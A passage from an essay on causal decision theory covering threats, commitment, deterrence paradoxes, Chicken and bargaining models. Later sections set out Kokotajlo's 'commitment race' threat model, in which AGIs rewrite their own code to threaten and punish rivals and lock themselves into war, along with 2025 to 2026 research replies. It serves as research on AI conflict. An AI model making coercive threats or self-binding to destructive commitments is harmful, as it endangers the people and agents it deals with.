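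If the owner knew that the man followed CDT and cared only about money, p would be zero, but few people could know this about a stranger. Suppose that out of every 100 people who make this threat, 15 are hot-tempered enough to throw the hammer after a refusal, and 85 are bluffing. If she can't tell them apart, she does better to pay them all, so the 85 bluffers collect $10 each. If only five were that hot-tempered, refusing would cost her $5 on average, and she would refuse everyone and occasionally replace a window.

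A threatener can therefore gain by seeming a little unstable. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling observes that the man is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener might also pretend to crave revenge, or pretend to believe, wrongly, that carrying out the threat would leave him only slightly worse off.

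Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can commit himself, either by binding himself irrevocably or by putting up a forfeit. He can also appear irrational, or make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do. Ellsberg adds that some people, such as Hitler, succeed by actually being irrational.

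A man who would throw the hammer may still be rational by CDT's standards. If revenge on someone who defied him is worth $20 to him, throwing leaves him $15 better off, and CDT recommends it. In that case, he has given the owner a warning. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a stricter view, on which a genuinely rational agent cannot have senseless and destructive revenge among his ends. CDT has no such restriction, so the owner learns little from knowing that the man follows it unless she also knows what he wants.

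She may not learn much from his past successes either. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that when a threat works, the victim gets no evidence that its maker would have carried it out.

### When a threat is worth making

A bluffer can walk away after a refusal, so if talk is free, any chance of payment makes bluffing worthwhile. A man who binds himself takes a risk. Suppose that he can commit himself, in a way that the owner can see, to throwing the hammer if she refuses. Let q be his probability that she will pay. He gains $10 if she does and loses $5 if she doesn't:

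U(threaten) = 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5

This is better than doing nothing when q is above one third. If the owner follows CDT and sees that he has bound himself, her p is close to 1 and she pays. If he knows this about her, his q is also close to 1, and the threat is worth almost $10 to him. So CDT recommends that he make the threat and that she give in. The critics are right about this case, which differs in only one way from the earlier game, in which she refused and he stayed at home.

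If he thought she would refuse more than two times out of three, he would not bind himself, but he has to think so before he binds himself. Schelling notes that showing disbelief doesn't help the threatened person once the other side has committed itself.

The man does not have to make throwing certain. Suppose he leaves the decision to a hot-tempered friend, who would throw the hammer after one refusal in five (p = 0.2). A CDT owner still pays the $10, but a refusal now costs the man only $1 on average, so the threat is worthwhile when q is above 1/11.

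He must commit himself to a response. If he simply threw the hammer first, he would be $5 poorer and she would have no reason to pay. Schelling makes this point with a game in which each player has two options. The player who wants to deter the other gains by committing himself to a reply that depends on what the other does, but not by moving first.

The owner also has to believe the man's implied promise to spare her window if she pays. Here she can, because throwing the hammer would cost him $5 even after she had paid. The same cost makes it hard to believe his threat to throw it if she refuses.

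If she refuses after he has bound himself, both have reason to regret the commitment, because the threat has failed and carrying it out would only add to the damage. Schelling observes that the two sides then share an interest in undoing the commitment but disagree about how, since different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes.

### The paradox of deterrence

A threatener who has no outside means of binding himself might try to do it by resolve alone. He would gain by really intending to throw the hammer, but if the other party refused, he would have no reason to throw it. Philosophers call this the paradox of deterrence and have discussed it mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

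In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders cannot rely on a bluff, because their rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and set back the world's recovery, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

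Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which do not depend on anyone carrying it out. It changes what the rival does, and if it succeeds, there is never an occasion to retaliate.

Kavka is mainly concerned with morality, but he finds the same conflict in rationality. Forming an intention may serve an agent's aims even when carrying it out would work against them. For example, a small country may be safer if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

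He then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. Such an agent bases his intentions on the reasons he sees for acting, and he can already see that the reasons will be against retaliating. He may vow to retaliate, but that is only trying to intend it. To succeed, he would have to become someone who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives, perhaps through re-education, so a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself.

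The man with the hammer faces the nonmoral version of this difficulty. If q is above one third and the owner could detect a sincere intention to throw the hammer, acquiring that intention would have good effects, so CDT would recommend acquiring it. But after a refusal, CDT would recommend keeping the hammer. He can foresee that he would follow this recommendation, so he cannot sincerely intend to throw.

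*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) shows that the difficulty arises even without an opponent. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you may then change your mind and not drink. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to punish you if you don't drink.

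By the afternoon, drinking cannot affect whether you have the money, so you have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you know tonight that you will reason this way tomorrow, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will show this. Kavka takes the case to show that intentions are only partly under our control, because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

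In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action. He judged the action it recommended irrational and concluded that the model was of no use to a rational player.

The toxin puzzle differs from deterrence in when your intention requires you to do something that harms you. *Credible Commitments* notes that a threat harms its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. The intention to drink is like a promise in this respect, since you face the toxin after the intention has earned the million. A deterrent intention requires a harmful act only if it has failed to deter.

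### Lewis's reply

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfill it. He is replying to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to act on it. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's reasoning is sensible only when a precommitment guarantees that the threatener will act.

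Lewis denies that his two judgments conflict, because they concern different acts. Forming the intention to retaliate may be the best way to prevent an attack today, while retaliating tomorrow would only cause more harm. He admits that an act we ought to do may cause one we ought not to do. His position fits CDT well, since the theory also assesses each act at the time of choice by the effects it would have.

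In a footnote, Lewis considers an objection. To implant an intention in yourself, you have to implant something that would move you to act on it, and this would be a desire. Acting on that desire serves one of your ends, so it is hard to see why it would be irrational. He replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with your others and acting on it doesn't serve your desires as a whole.

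This reply is weaker than the rest of his case. It works if the man with the hammer still prefers, on balance, to walk away. But if the man has come to value revenge at $20, all things considered, then under CDT he should throw, however he acquired the desire.

Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, objects on practical grounds to judging a threat separately from the act of carrying it out. She considers practices such as a police force's threatening to shoot fleeing suspects. If nobody meant to carry out such threats, people would eventually realize it, so anyone who defends making the threats must also defend acting on them. She allows that Lewis could be right in theory and that an isolated bluff might work. Her objection is a good one against institutions that make the same threat for years, but it doesn't apply to a single threat like the one in the shop.

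Lewis also thinks that the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of his country had survived or what weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might still save something, so he could never know that it would achieve only revenge. He could intend to strike back only if doing so would be right, and that intention would be frightening enough to deter the enemy. The enemy also could not be sure that he would show such restraint when angry.

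Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested that deterrence must still rely on a paradoxical threat in the background, because the only possible reply to an all-out attack would be useless revenge. Lewis answers that nobody could tell at the time that an attack was all-out, and that deterrence does not require an intention to take useless revenge.

In the terms of the shop example, he claims that p is already high enough. When the harm is the destruction of a country, even a small probability of retaliation can deter, so the nation does not need to make itself vengeful. His evidence is that a far smaller arsenal seemed to deter Stalin. This is suggestive, but something else may have prevented war.

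The man with the hammer cannot rely on this kind of uncertainty if the owner knows that he only wants money. Both can see that throwing the hammer after a refusal would achieve nothing. To get his $10, he has to change what he would do after she refuses and let her see the change before she answers.

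## Commitment: why moving first reverses the result

So far only the man with the hammer has had a way to bind himself. If the shop owner had one too, the result would depend on which of them used it first. This is easiest to see in the game of Chicken, where both players have the same options.

### Chicken

Two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight.

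| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3 for her, 3 for him | 1 for her, 5 for him |
| She goes straight | 5 for her, 1 for him | 0 for both (they crash) |

Suppose he pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window while she watches. She is now certain that he will go straight. Swerving gets her 1 and going straight gets her 0, so under CDT she swerves, and he gets 5. If she had thrown her wheel out first, he would have faced the same choice and swerved, and she would have got 5. Both drivers follow CDT in both cases, and the one who commits first gets 5.

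If both still have their wheels, her choice depends on what she expects. Let s be her probability that he will swerve. Then

U(straight) = 5s

U(swerve) = 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s

Going straight is better when s, the probability that the other driver swerves, is above one third. A CDT driver who thinks the other is timid therefore goes straight without any commitment. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In each, one driver goes straight and gets 5 while the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability one third, and they crash four times in nine. A driver who visibly commits to going straight selects the equilibrium in which she gets the 5.

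### What a commitment needs

The car buyer's penalty contract works the same way as throwing out a steering wheel. In a similar example from Schelling, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The forfeit has to be large enough, because if it were only $2,000, the buyer could still pay $17,500 and come out $500 ahead.

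The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. A buyer who keeps it secret gives up his freedom to pay more and gains nothing, just as a driver who quietly drops her steering wheel on the floor does nothing to make the other driver swerve. Publicity alone can sometimes create a commitment. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the company can easily pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The company can then see that the leaders could lose their positions if they accept $1.60. Because this tactic works only if outsiders learn both the original demand and the final settlement, an opponent with no constituency of its own may insist on secret talks.

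The commitment also has to be hard to undo. In the house bet, the third party collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Schelling suggests choosing someone who is hard to reach, or betting with so many people that dealing with them all would cost too much. He also imagines firms that would hold such contracts and whose business would depend on never renegotiating them. Another method is to send an agent with fixed instructions, such as a buyer whose board has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

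Vague terms can also undo a commitment. An opponent may argue that a demand tied to "productivity" has several meanings, and that whoever made it can accept less without breaking his word. Schelling thinks a round number or a principle is easier to hold to than a figure like $2.07½, which is hard to defend against $2.02¼.

The timing of a commitment matters most. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the two sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. He then supposes that they bargain by letter, so an offer binds the writer when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. If two letters cross in the mail, they can commit the writers to prices that don't match, and there is no sale. It can therefore help to be unable to receive messages, because someone who can't learn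 of the other side's commitment in time can't be deterred by it. If the other side knows this, it has to be the one to hold back.

People who expect threats can use the same methods. A police officer who writes the license number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer be talked out of issuing it, so threatening him is pointless. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the lock. But Schelling stresses that real life has nothing as simple as "cross my heart". Most means of commitment are ambiguous or only occasionally available, and rarely are they equally available to both sides.

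### When backing down has a price

Economists have built models of commitments that may fail. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, credits Crawford (1982) with the first formal model. In that model, two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to his own or backs down and accepts the other's offer. If both stick, neither gets anything. Backing down has a cost, which the players don't know when they make their demands. It is either zero or more than the whole surplus. Each player independently has probability q of facing the high cost, which leaves him unable to back down.

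In Crawford's model, each player then learns only his own cost. Dutta also studies a version in which each player learns both costs, as they might when newspapers and opinion polls show how much a retreat would hurt each side. His example is the dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew at first how the public would react. Hazare attracted enormous support, which made retreat very costly for him, and the government eventually backed down.

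For any q, with only these two possible costs, both versions have an equilibrium in which the bargain fails with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of failure.

To see why, suppose that in the car sale the buyer and the seller would each ask for $1,500 of the $3,000 surplus, and that q is 0.2. The seller considers asking for $2,900 instead. With probability 0.16 she will be stuck and the buyer will not, so he will give in and she will get $1,400 more than before, an average gain of $224. With probability 0.04 both will be stuck and she will lose her $1,500, an average loss of $60. In every other case she can back down at no cost and still get at least $1,500, so she asks for $2,900. The buyer has the same reason to overreach, and if both do so, they lose the sale whenever both are stuck.

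At q = 0.6 the larger demand no longer pays, since the expected gain falls to 0.24 × $1,400 = $336 and the expected loss rises to 0.36 × $1,500 = $540. An equal split can then be an equilibrium, but the bad equilibrium remains. At q = 0.9 the players in that equilibrium lose the sale 81% of the time.

Dutta finds that this risk of deadlock often disappears when the cost of retreat can take any value over a range and each player has a slightly imprecise idea of the actual costs. Deadlock then cannot occur in equilibrium if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. A player who demands more leaves the other with less to accept, so the other is more likely to stick to his own demand, and the first player's commitment is less likely to succeed. Dutta contrasts this with a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which chance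 alone decides whose commitment holds. In that model, the size of a demand doesn't affect the probability that the other side gives way, so both players demand everything and always risk getting nothing.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, removes the uncertainty by assuming that both sides know the costs of retreat from the start. These costs rise with the amount conceded. Suppose that each side in the car sale loses $1 in reputation for every dollar by which it backs down. The buyer demands $2,100, which leaves the seller $900. The seller demands $1,900, so the demands exceed the surplus by $1,000. If the seller gives in, she gets $900 but loses $1,000, so she prefers no sale. If the buyer gives in, he gets $1,100 and loses $1,000, which still leaves him $100 ahead. The buyer therefore gives in, because his large demand left the seller too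 little to make conceding worthwhile.

Let k₁ be the seller's cost for each dollar conceded and k₂ the buyer's. In equilibrium the two sides ask for shares that add up to exactly the surplus, and the shares satisfy

k₂ / (1 + k₁) ≤ buyer's share / seller's share ≤ (1 + k₂) / k₁

When the cost of retreating is 1 for both sides, each gets between $1,000 and $2,000. If the buyer's cost rises to 3, he gets between $1,800 and $2,400. A bargainer therefore gets a better price by making retreat more painful for himself, and the sale always goes through.

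Later models let the bargaining continue after a failed round. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the players agree at once if they would abandon any plan that both could improve on. Without that condition, there are also equilibria in which they open with extreme demands and gradually soften them. Ellingsen and Miettinen's (2014) *Tough negotiations* studies commitments that lapse after a random time. The negotiators commit themselves to incompatible offers, wait, and settle when one of the commitments lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the settlement.

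The voting rule matters in larger groups. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists when everyone has to agree, but never under majority rule, presumably because a majority can leave out anyone who has committed to demanding too much.

Deadlock is most likely when both sides must take their positions before either knows whose position will hold, and when demanding more does not make the other side harder to move. When the parties know what each would lose by backing down, those losses mostly affect how they divide the gain.

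### CDT's case for binding oneself

Under CDT, binding oneself is an act like any other, valued by its effects. Suppose the shop owner can have her takings drop into a safe she cannot open and put a sign in the window saying so. A man who reads the sign knows she cannot pay him. Binding himself to throw the hammer would then only lose him $5, so he stays away. If she thinks that without the safe there is an even chance of such a threat this year, she expects to lose $5, so under CDT she should install the safe if it costs less than that.

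The responder in the ultimatum game can gain much more by visibly binding herself, before the offer, to refuse anything below $9. The proposer then no longer doubts that she would refuse less, and she has the advantage that he had in the original game.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this reversal by having pairs of players divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, responders could first announce a minimum that they could not later lower. If players cared only about money, responders should have demanded €10. Most asked for about half or only a little more, and their demands were less aggressive than proposers' offers in the ordinary ultimatum game. In another version, both sides could commit at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait to see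 the responder's demand, but they committed anyway, again to about half. By the late rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached agreement, while players of the ordinary game were still losing money to refusals. Commitments rarely conflicted, probably because an equal split was an obvious point to converge on.

An agent can also bind itself by changing how it makes decisions. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* starts with a blackmailer who predicts people almost perfectly and demands $100 to keep a secret. He loses a little by making a threat, so he makes one only when he predicts that his victim will pay. The post observes that anyone who can bind herself beforehand not to pay should do so, because he will then leave her alone. It proposes covering all such cases at once by resolving always to act as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act.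 CDT can recommend making this resolution, though whether it is rational to keep it later is a separate question.

Newcomb's problem shows when CDT stops recommending commitment. Suppose a CDT agent learns tonight that the predictor will examine her tomorrow and then fill the boxes. If she can turn herself into someone who takes only the opaque box, CDT recommends doing so, because the change makes the predictor very likely to put the million there. If the predictor examined her yesterday, CDT advises against the change, because it cannot affect what is in the opaque box and would only cost her the $1,000 in the transparent one.

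A CDT agent rewriting its own decision rule would therefore include a cutoff date. The new rule would take account of predictions based on the agent as it is from now on, and ignore those based on the agent as it was before. Decision theorists on the forums call the result "Son of CDT". The *Reframing* post says that people need not worry about the date, since nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. That may be true of detailed predictions, but a blackmailer may rely on a rough generalization, for instance that most shop owners pay. A shop owner who privately resolves not to pay does nothing to change that generalization. To deter him, she has to make her resolution visible, just as Schelling's buyer has to show the seller his bet.

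When a CDT agent has time to prepare, whether it defers depends on who commits first. A CDT seller who signs her own contract before the buyer signs his does not give in to him, and can make him give in to her. She still concedes if he bound himself first, if she had no way to bind herself, or if she didn't see the need in time. Critics can also object that she must take steps to get protection that a person known to refuse threats already has. She therefore has a strong reason to commit early, but these objections are much narrower than the claim that CDT agents always give way.

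### The commitment race

Kokotajlo argues that this hurry is dangerous in itself. His argument concerns the agents he calls consequentialists, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Such an agent is a "bully". It will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
2. It is also a "coward". It gives in to credible threats.
3. An agent that binds itself can therefore largely control any other that learns of the commitment while still free.
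4. So each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done, and before it has thought for very long.
5. Agents that bind themselves in ignorance of one another may commit to incompatible positions, and the result can be disastrous for all of them.

Once the man with the hammer could bind himself, he and the shop owner behaved as steps 1 and 2 describe. Kokotajlo allows that reputation usually keeps people from behaving this way. Even such an agent will not hand its lunch money to a school bully if that would invite more bullying. But he thinks the pattern can return when the stakes are high enough or the effects on reputation are weak enough.

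"First" in this argument refers to the order in which agents learn things, which may differ from the order in which they act. If she throws away her steering wheel at noon and he throws away his at one o'clock without having heard about hers, neither has moved first in this sense.

For someone deciding alone, free information can never lower the expected value of her choice, since she can always ignore it. Step 4 shows that this rule can fail in Chicken. A driver can be worse off for being able to see the other driver, because he will throw away his steering wheel if he knows that she will notice and swerve.

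But committing is risky if the driver must decide whether to throw out her wheel before she can see whether the other driver still has his. Throwing it out means going straight whatever he does, so by the earlier calculation it beats swerving only if the probability s that he swerves is above one third. At s = 0.4, she expects a payoff of 2 from throwing it out and 1.8 from swerving. At s = 0.3, she expects 1.5 from throwing it out and 1.6 from swerving, so she should keep the wheel.

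The gamble is more attractive if she fears coming second. The threshold of one third assumes that if she keeps her wheel and he has not yet thrown out his, both will swerve and get 3. But if she believes he is sure to bind himself first if she waits, waiting is worth only 1. Binding herself is then better if the chance that he is still free to swerve is above one fifth, so she would accept a risk of almost 80% that both crash.

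Two drivers who both think this way may both throw out their wheels and get nothing. But step 5 does not follow merely from their being CDT agents. If she expects him to reason as she does and to bind himself, her s falls to zero, and under CDT she should swerve. A disaster requires at least one driver to be unsure or wrong about the other. Schelling noted that the possibility of simultaneous commitment discourages people from committing themselves. How much it discourages them depends on how well they can judge each other, and agents who bind themselves early have had little time to learn about each other.

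Kokotajlo's example involves two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. After thinking about game theory, each rewrites itself to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two standards can give different answers, and when the systems meet many years later, each is a bully by the other's definition. Their commitments lock them into war, though neither set out to exploit anyone. An even split helped people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, but it doesn't help parties who disagree about what counts as even.

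Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think artificial agents are more exposed to this danger than people are. Unlike a person, a program can commit itself to lifelong revenge at will, by changing its code. Others may also find its commitments easier to believe, especially if they can inspect or simulate it. Some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against, so they have less reason to refrain from threats. Concern for reputation may restrain them less, partly because the threats can be more devastating and partly because they may not expect to live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He adds that people make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, particularly where there is no government, and that developers should want AGIs to do so less than people do.

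One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the bad outcome and choose better commitments. He replies that they will weigh the value of thinking longer against the value of committing early, and that the value of committing early will lead them to commit much sooner than is good for them as a group. They might therefore bind themselves while still less wise than the people raising the objection. Another objection is that an AGI foolish enough to accept this argument would accept other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but does not want to rely on it.

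Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is big. The argument is strongest where agents bargain by predicting one another without communicating, since bluffing is then impossible and thinking longer can itself reveal what others have committed to. He believes such agents have a strong incentive to become updateless, which would amount to making many commitments at once. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that this probably would not end the race, because updateless agents may still start from different notions of fairness.

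### Replies from 2025 and 2026

An April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes the time pressure in step 4. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The post argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it looks at what the other has done and before it uses so much computing power in deciding that nobody else can simulate it. Because neither side looks before committing, neither can profit from going first.

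This makes blind commitment the normal case, so the post tries to make it less dangerous. Two agents divide a pie, and each commits to a share without seeing the other's demand. If both ask for 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Without the extra punishment, an agent would lose only the excess, so it could safely demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for 30%.

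The scheme works well only when mistakes are small. Under the same rule, each side loses three points for every point that both demand beyond half. If both ask for 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both ask for two-thirds, they destroy the whole pie. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands accurately enough to avoid this, which assumes much of what Kokotajlo doubts.

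Within days, the author had found a more serious problem. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give in to anyone who became immovable without knowing about the exception. On the post's assumptions, the exception helps the agent when it meets such an opponent and does not encourage anyone to become one. But if agents adopt it, becoming immovable without knowing about it is again a winning strategy. The author now says that commitment races may remain a serious problem, and claims only that the scheme could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

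The Center on Long-Term Risk also takes the danger seriously. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict. Each could protect itself by promising to drop the demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but it may keep its demand unconditional because it expects the other to exploit such a promise by demanding more.

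The center therefore looks for ways to make the clash less harmful without changing the demands. It uses the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, suppose two agents are deciding what values to give a successor, and one demands 50% of the say while the other demands 80%. As things stand, the clash would end with one of them setting off a doomsday device. Each could keep its demand but add a clause to its program so that, if they clash and the other has a similar clause, they still fight but without the device.

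In Chicken, making a crash less harmful can encourage drivers to go straight, a difficulty that the agenda acknowledges. Suppose the drivers pad their cars so that a crash is worth 0.5 to each instead of 0. If they drive as before, both are better off. But going straight is now worth 5s + 0.5(1 − s), which is better than swerving when s is above one fifth instead of one third, so each driver needs less confidence that the other will swerve. If padding leads to more crashes, the other driver may refuse to take part. The center says that agents will accept such arrangements only if taking part does not encourage higher demands, but it has not yet settled how to define that condition.

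The center also proposes surrogate goals. An agent makes itself care about something harmless, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that instead and do little damage if they carry out the threat. The center suggests that this may work only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

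## Bargaining when neither side is committed

The drivers and shop owners who gave way under CDT did so because they knew the other party was already committed. The broader claim is that CDT agents concede in bargaining generally, so it needs testing on bargains in which neither side is committed.

### Two claims on $10

The simplest such bargain is the Nash demand game, which John Nash published in 1953. Two people secretly claim shares of $10, and both get nothing if their claims total more than $10. The two car traders with their envelopes were playing the same game for $3,000.

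Every exact division is again a Nash equilibrium. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that there are also equilibria in which neither player's claim is predictable. In one of them, each player claims either $3 or $7. Claiming $3 always pays $3, while claiming $7 pays only if the other player claims $3, so the two are equally good when the other player has a 3/7 chance of claiming $3. Both players then claim $7 about a third of the time and get nothing. Both claiming the whole $10 is also an equilibrium, because neither could gain by asking for less.

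CDT gives no advice in this game until the agent has some beliefs about the other player. Suppose she thinks that he will claim $5 with probability q and $8 otherwise. Her two sensible options are to claim $5 herself or to claim $2, which is safe in both cases:

U(claim $5) = 5q

U(claim $2) = 2

Claiming $5 is better when q is above 0.4. If the greedy claim she fears is $9 instead of $8, playing safe gets her only $1, so claiming $5 is better whenever q is above 0.2. If it is $6, playing safe gets her $4, and q has to be above 0.8. The larger the greedy claim, the more confident she has to be that he will make it for playing safe to be the better choice.

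Unlike the responder in the ultimatum game, she has to choose without knowing what he has asked for. The claim that CDT agents concede to each other also can't be true in general. If two CDT agents both believed it, each would expect the other to claim $2 and so would claim $8.

### Where the probabilities come from

One source of q is experience. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Vanderschraaf (2018) simulated players who repeatedly face the same bargaining problem and learn from what others have claimed. They can settle on various divisions. He thinks two are likely to stand out, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. A CDT agent will claim what she has learned people in her position get, whether that is $2 or the same $5 as everyone else.

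An agent with no experience might think the other player is equally likely to make any claim from $0 to $10. If both players think this, each expects a claim of x to succeed with probability (10 − x)/10 and to be worth x(10 − x)/10 on average, which is highest at x = 5. Both claim $5, and the bargain succeeds, but each was wrong about the other, who was always going to claim exactly $5. Rasmusen makes a similar complaint about a 1979 model by Alvin Roth, in which each player chooses the best claim under a particular belief about the other's claim, and the two beliefs are inconsistent.

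A more careful player would ask what the other expects of her. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a test that takes this into account, which he called ratifiability, and others adapted it to CDT. In the version that Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, uses, an act X is ratifiable if

U_X(X) ≥ U_X(X′) for every alternative X′

The subscript means that the agent evaluates both acts with the beliefs she would have if she knew she was going to do X. To apply this to games, Harper borrows an argument from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The player supposes that X is her part of the solution, that the other player has worked this out, and that he makes a best response.

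Suppose she is going to claim $2. His best response is $8, and against $8 she can do no better than $2, so her claim is ratifiable. By the same reasoning, every claim is ratifiable, including $5 and $8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice among several ratifiable options as an open problem for CDT.

Philosophers have worried more about cases in which nothing is ratifiable. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) discusses the best-known case, in which a man learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. The appointment is based on a reliable prediction of where he will be, so deciding on either city gives him evidence that he should go to the other. His beliefs change as he deliberates, and a theory of how they change might also help with the demand game.

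### How deliberation can settle the matter

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed such a theory in the 1980s. As Harper describes it, an undecided agent gives a probability to each of her own options. She works out what each is worth, and what her undecided state is worth on average, and then shifts probability toward the options that beat the average. One rule for doing this is

new P(X) = P(X) × U(X) / U(undecided)

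Harper calls this the Darwin rule because it comes from models of evolution, where types that do better than average become more common. For games, Skyrms assumes that both players know each other's starting probabilities and rule, so each can carry out the other's calculation and use the result as a forecast. Deliberation ends when another round would change nothing, and Skyrms showed that under these assumptions it ends only at Nash equilibria.

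Joyce argues that CDT has always required something like this. On his view, an agent uses the formula to evaluate her options given her present beliefs, but she should act on that evaluation only once it reflects all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including any from her own deliberation. Armendt similarly says that an agent should choose using the beliefs she has at the time of choice, not the ones she started with.

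Suppose she is choosing between claiming $5 and $2, he is choosing between claiming $5 and $8, and each starts with a 50% probability of claiming $5. Claiming $5 is worth $2.50 to her and claiming $2 is worth $2, so her undecided state is worth the average, $2.25. Her probability of claiming $5 rises to 0.5 × 2.50/2.25, or about 56%. For him, claiming $5 is worth $5 and claiming $8 is worth $4, so his probability of claiming $5 also rises to about 56%. The table shows how these probabilities change for this pair and for another that starts at 30%.

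| Step | She claims $5 (50% start) | He claims $5 (50% start) | She claims $5 (30% start) | He claims $5 (30% start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 24% | 28% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% | 12% | 19% |
| 5 | 92% | 96% | 2% | 10% |

The first pair ends with $5 each. In the second pair, she claims $2 and he claims $8. She concedes because both players initially thought she probably would, and each step of their reasoning made them surer of it.

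In this example, only he can overreach. If both players can claim $2, $5 or $8 and start with equal probabilities for all three, the rule leads to $5 each. Two players who start out identical can never settle on an unequal division this way, because their probabilities stay identical. But if both start with a low probability for $5, they can end up with a 25% chance of claiming $2 and a 75% chance of claiming $8, in which case both claim $8 56% of the time.

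Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius both accept that rational deliberation can leave an agent divided like this, and that she may regret the option she takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the option's rationality, but Joyce does not.

Harper also applies the Darwin rule to an empty threat. One player can comply with a demand or defy it, and the other can attack or back down. If she complies, she gets 0.5 and he gets 1. If she defies him and he backs down, she gets 1 and he gets 0.5. If she defies him and he attacks, both get nothing. Both players start at even odds, and after six steps she is 90% likely to defy him and he is 98% likely to back down.

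Harper says they will reach this outcome from any start at which he isn't already certain to attack. That is true if he chooses after seeing her defy him, because he then abandons the attack in a single step, but it is false if they choose at the same time. Suppose the players start with a 10% chance that she defies him and a 10% chance that he backs down. After two steps, the chance that she defies him has fallen to 0.5%, while the chance that he backs down has risen only to 10.6%, and it hardly changes after that. Planning to attack makes him no worse off if she is going to comply, so he has almost no reason to change his plan.

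Critics of CDT could use this result. An agent may reason her way to conceding if everyone, including herself, expects her to, even when nobody has made a commitment. But CDT doesn't supply that expectation, and an agent who follows it from an even start will defy the same threat. Harper draws on another game, in which an even start leads the players to what he considers the wrong equilibrium, to conclude that the approach needs some account of which starting points are reasonable.

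### Offers and counteroffers

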